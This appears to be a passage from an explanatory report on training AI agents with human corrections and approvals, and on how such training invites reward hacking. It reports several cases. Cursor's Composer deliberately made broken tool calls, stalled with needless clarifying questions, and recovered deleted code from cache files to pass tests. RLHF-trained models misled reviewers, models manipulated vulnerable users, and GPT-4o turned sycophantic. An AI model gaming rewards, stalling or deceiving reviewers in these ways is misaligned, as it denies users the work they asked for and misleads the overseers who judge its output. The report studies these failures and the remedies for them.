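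Chen and colleagues also used their process reward model to check the agent's actions as it worked, without changing its weights. The agent proposed three possible actions at each step, and the checker picked the one with the highest score. This raised the success rate to 37.9%, a gain about two thirds as large as the gain from training. In a separate test of label quality, the success rate was 36.2% with a checker trained on human labels that were 98% accurate, and 33.6% with one trained on a model's labels that were 86% accurate. The more accurate labels gave the better result, as expected, but the difference is only three tasks.

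Shang and colleagues avoided the cost of human labels by having a language model judge the steps. They trained an agent to use a browser, a spreadsheet and presentation software, and tested it on 140 tasks, 75 of which were also used in training. It completed 22.6% before training, 30.4% after training with whole-run rewards, and 34.5% with step scores added. Each figure is the average of three tests of the same agent, and the results varied by more than five points between tests, so the four-point gain from step scores is uncertain.

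The judge was unreliable. On a benchmark where people had labeled every step, it found 57% of the wrong steps, and only 31% of its flags were correct. Shang and colleagues' result suggests that such scores can still be useful in training, where each score has a small effect and some errors cancel out. The same judge would be frustrating to use as a monitor, because an operator would have to investigate every false flag.

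### Written feedback during training

A low score for step 5 doesn't show what was wrong with it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company used short written hints to train the model behind its coding agent. The model was available by May 2026, when TechTalks' *How Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* discussed the method.

In Cursor's example, the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, receives the error "Tool not found", and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. To correct it, Cursor inserts a hint at the faulty turn, such as a reminder that lists the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the missing tool. Cursor then trains the model to behave without the hint as it does with it, moving

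π(next token | context) toward π(next token | context, hint)

for that turn only. The hint works like a temporary instruction, and training turns its effect into a lasting change in the weights.

For the aquarium run, the hint might be "The official price list includes children's tickets." Suppose this raises the chance that the model opens the list from 10% to 80%. Training would then move the model toward opening it 80% of the time without the hint. A hint that gave the price would do harm, because the model could write it down immediately, and training would encourage it to state prices it hadn't looked up. Yang and colleagues discarded corrections that contained the final answer to prevent a similar problem. The method also requires a model that can use the hint. If the model can't navigate the price list even with help, it needs a demonstration.

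Cursor applied the method to coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but doesn't report how much the method helped by itself. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents. Cursor had also trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version, so the ranking can't be credited to the hints.

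Cursor doesn't say who or what writes the hints. In *ComputerSD* (2026), a paper on agents that use a computer, a language model judged 34,188 steps and wrote guidance on what to do and what to avoid. An operator's comment could serve the same purpose, but it may need rewriting first, because a useful hint has to point toward a better action and a comment like "This price is a guess" only describes the fault. Separately, Cursor retrains its model on signals from live users, in cycles of about five hours.

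### What the interface has to record

Whether a correction can be used for training depends on what the interface saved when the operator made it.

| Route | State before the correction | Rejected action | Replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Required | Optional | Required | Optional |
| Preference between actions | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Step label | Required | Required | Optional | Optional |
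| Written feedback | Required | Required | Optional | Required |

Step labels also require a record of the good steps, because a model trained only on rejected actions can't learn to tell good steps from bad ones. The trainer needs both runs and the operator's choice between them to rank whole runs.

The state has to include everything the model received before it acted: the instructions, earlier messages, tool results, screenshots and any summary that replaced part of the conversation. A screenshot of the ticket page alone doesn't show whether anyone had told the agent to use official prices. Xiaomi's records include the task, the screenshot, the earlier actions, the agent's original action, the corrected action, the type of error and the annotator's reason. The company removes names, phone numbers and order numbers before annotators see the run.

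Ordinary controls often lose part of this. When an operator refuses an approval prompt, the interface can save the state and the rejected action, but it has no replacement action unless the operator suggests one. If the operator instead looks up the child's price in their own browser and corrects the total by hand, the log contains no sign that the agent made a mistake. A stop button is ambiguous because people also stop an agent when they change their minds. A short menu of reasons, such as "wrong", "unsafe" and "I changed my mind", would keep a trainer from treating every interruption as an error.

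The interface should also record who carried out each step, so that a trainer doesn't mistake the operator's actions for the agent's. *CUADebug* (2026), a study of failed computer-use runs, had annotators record the evidence for each correction and their confidence in it. A trainer can use these records to leave out doubtful cases or have a second person review them.

Each correction also needs a record of which model version made the mistake. An old correction becomes less useful if a newer model no longer reaches the same situation, but discarding it could bring the mistake back. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), which trains robot hands, handles this by drawing a fixed share of each training batch from the newest corrections and the rest from older demonstrations and corrections.

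## What happens when a model is trained on what people approve?

Approvals take almost no effort to collect, unlike corrections and step labels, which take an operator's time. A company already has a record of every suggestion its users accepted and every answer they gave a thumbs-up, and it can turn each one into a reward. But people also approve faulty work. If a model can learn which faults its reviewers miss, training may make its work more convincing without making it more correct.

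### When looking right pays better than being right

Suppose an agent earns 1 point when a reviewer approves its work and nothing otherwise. Reviewers approve 95% of sound work and 60% of flawed work, so sound work earns 0.95 points on average and flawed work 0.60. Because of this 0.35-point difference, training favors sound work even though reviewers approve most flawed work.

Now suppose the agent finds a way to present flawed work that gets 97% of it approved. It might put a guessed ticket price in a neat table, or write code that passes the few tests reviewers usually try. Flawed work then earns 0.97, slightly more than sound work.

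This can happen without the agent doing anything wrong on purpose. The agent in the table starts out getting 70% of its tasks right.

| Change in the agent | Tasks right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.845 |
| Gets more tasks right | 80% | 0.880 |
| Gets every task right | 100% | 0.950 |
| Presents its flawed work more convincingly | 70% | 0.956 |

The better presentation earns more than perfect accuracy, and it may be much easier to learn.

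The example assumes that approval is the only reward, that the agent happens to try the convincing presentation during training, and that reviewers don't realize that it is misleading them. It also assumes that the presentation doesn't raise approval of sound work. If it raised that approval to 99%, sound work would still earn more reward than flawed work, but by only 0.02 points instead of 0.35.

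Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what such a reward does to a model trained with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Let J be the approval rate for sound work minus the approval rate for flawed work. If p is the share of attempts that are flawed, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, flawed attempts die out, and a smaller J only makes this slower. When J is zero, training has no consistent direction, and when J is negative, flawed attempts take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell as the formula predicts. In the example above, J starts at 0.35 and ends at −0.02. The change comes from the agent's own learning, so a developer who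 measured J only at the start would expect training to go well.

Random mistakes by reviewers are much less dangerous. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a model's best unit-test score at different rates of random reward error. The score was 0.892 when the reward was wrong for 5% of correct and 5% of incorrect answers, and 0.878 when half of the incorrect answers earned a reward. Most of these scores come from one training run each, so small differences mean little. A model can't exploit errors that follow no pattern, but reviewers predictably try simple tests and accept sensible-looking processes, and a model can learn to pass those tests and make its process look sensible.

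Reward hacking occurs when a model scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives invented references as an example. Telling a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced requires looking up the sources, and the paper observes that training on preferences skips this laborious step. Similarly, a model rewarded for reasoning text that looks careful or harmless learns to write such text whatever drives its actions, which makes the text less informative.

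### Cursor Tab: learning when to stay silent

Cursor, the company behind the Composer agent, has trained two models on what its users do. The first, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

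0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%, so the model gets the most reward by suggesting nothing when p is lower. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method needs data from the current version of the model, since older suggestions show what worked for an earlier version. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects their responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

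The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all the suggestions that disappeared were ones they would have rejected.

Acceptance is a fairly good reward for Tab because the programmer usually knows what they were about to write and can compare it with the suggestion. It is a worse reward for a finished run, because the reviewer may not know what a correct result looks like.

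### Composer: avoiding the judgment

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar method for Cursor's coding agent. Developers usually train such agents on simulated tasks, but they find it much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Cursor instead collects billions of tokens from real sessions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

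Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

Cursor doesn't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. Either way, users' responses improved modestly, and speed improved more.

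Composer also learned to game the reward in two ways. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call. Composer began deliberately making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Training made ordinary failures less likely but did not discourage broken calls, so their share of failures could grow. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

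The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some requests do need clarifying, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilized, though it doesn't describe the new formula.

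Tab's reward has the same feature, since it doesn't penalize the model for showing no suggestion. This works for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. But a user who asks an agent for a change and gets a question instead still needs the change.

Cursor argues that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, while people trying to finish their work will complain. This is a good argument about broken calls and needless questions, which users can see, but it doesn't apply to silent defects. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed 61% of silent defects even after checking the code. An edit with an unnoticed defect stays in the code and would count as a success on Cursor's first measure. Cursor reports that measure as a test result and doesn't say whether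 it is also part of the reward.

Replacing people with automatic tests doesn't solve the problem either. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from software projects and rewarded the model for rebuilding them so that the tests passed. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor detected these workarounds with monitoring agents.

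### Does human feedback teach models to mislead?

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models on two tasks, then had people judge answers from before and after training without telling them which were which.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. The programming reward imitated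 human reviewers rather than using their judgments directly. Reviewers in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

In all three setups, reviewers approved more answers after the model was trained, but hardly more of the answers were correct. The table shows how often reviewers approved wrong answers.

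| Task and reward | Before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The paper's summary gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers approved wrong answers about 60% more often in both cases.

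The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, and the model's incorrect programs could pass all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this shows about ordinary training. They inspected the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passages. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward could favor only answers that sounded right. When they repeated the training with the general reward,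 full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information by design, because real reviewers also lack time to read everything. This reasonably describes many reviewers, but the paper doesn't mention that its reward models had no access to the passages, a setup that a developer would normally try to avoid.

The critique is also limited, because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human reviewers. When they used the shortened passages again with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so something else must have contributed to the original result. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense programs. The critics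 think the reported effects are inflated there too, but they didn't retrain that model.

The reading results are now weak evidence about well-run training, but better evidence of what happens when neither the model nor the reward distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Agents could be trained under similar conditions if the people rewarding them read only the closing message and not the log.

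Other research supports the general concern, which Chandna and colleagues accept. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, models learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to find in a random sample of conversations. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements.

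### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Because this early assessment covers several changes made at once, it doesn't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

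The ratings were also part of the evidence that the update was safe to release. A small group of users had tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because the users' responses were good. Such responses can't reveal flattery in a model that has learned to please users. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision.

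### Which remedies could help?

In the approval example, flawed work with a convincing presentation earned 0.97 and sound work 0.95. Suppose a later check takes the point away from a share s of the flawed work that reviewers approved, and never penalizes sound work. Flawed work then earns

0.97 × (1 − s).

Sound work scores higher than flawed work once s, the share of approved flaws that the check catches, exceeds about 2%. But the check must catch 38% of them to restore the original advantage of 0.35 points.

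**Delayed outcomes.** One possible check is to wait and see how the work turns out. The family in the aquarium example will learn the real ticket price when they visit, whatever the agent's report said. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a shopping assistant. A customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see which products had it. The study scored the customer's real benefit as −1 for a product without the feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

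Researchers trained two assistants on customers' ratings. Customers rated the first right after the conversation. Its ratings rose, but the customers' real benefit fell below zero because the assistant learned to claim features that the products lacked. Customers rated the second after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, and both its ratings and the real benefit rose. A language model played the customers during training, but the researchers also report that human participants in a later test had better results with the second assistant.

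The outcomes don't have to be real, as long as the assistant's claims can't influence them. A shopping outcome is easy to simulate because the product either has the feature or lacks it, but simulating the effects of a subtle software defect would require knowing that the defect exists. Waiting for real outcomes is slow. If Cursor released a new model every five hours, a defect that surfaced after 30 days could come from a model 144 versions old. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help when users later regret an answer, but not when they never discover that it was wrong.

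A developer could instead have experts audit a random sample of approved work. If they audit 5% of it and catch every flaw, s is only 5%, and flawed work still earns 0.92. A larger penalty, about 6.6 points for each flaw the experts find, would restore the advantage of 0.35. However, rare, large penalties make training less stable, and experts who wrongly fault sound work would do more damage.

The experts also need more time and better evidence than the original reviewers had, such as the full log, or the same presentation may mislead them. The GPT-4o case somewhat supports relying on expert judgment, since a few testers noticed a problem that did not show up in the user data. But those testers were forming an impression of a new model before release, not auditing a random sample for use in training. The case also shows that an audit is useful only if the company acts on it.

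**AI critics.** A second model can point out possible faults before the reviewer decides. In the programming experiment, the most common failure was that participants never tested the risk that mattered, and a critic could suggest the missing test. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had seldom evaluated such assistance on subtle, misleading errors. Their own attempt at automatic detection shows why such evaluation is important, since a probe that almost perfectly detected flaws planted in one model did little better than chance on the models they had trained with RLHF.

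Developers should therefore test critics on the errors that training actually produces. Reviewers tend to adopt a model's suggestions, so a critic that wrongly reports "no problems found" might make them more likely to approve flawed work. If the critic's verdict becomes part of the reward, the agent can also learn to satisfy the critic.

Quick approvals would be easy to leave out of training, but doing so would have removed few of the errors that reviewers made on the trained model's programs in Wen and colleagues' study. Reviewers took slightly longer over those programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and still made more mistakes. In the programming experiment, participants did spend less time on tasks where they missed a defect, though part of the difference was time spent on repairs.

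The filter could also create a new loophole, much as discarding broken tool calls did for Composer. If only slow approvals earn a reward, an agent can increase its reward by writing code that is harder to read and so takes longer to review. It is safer to use review times to choose which approvals an expert should recheck, in addition to a random sample. Approval prompts need particular care because Claude Code's users approve nearly all of them, so rewarding approval does little to distinguish right actions from wrong ones.
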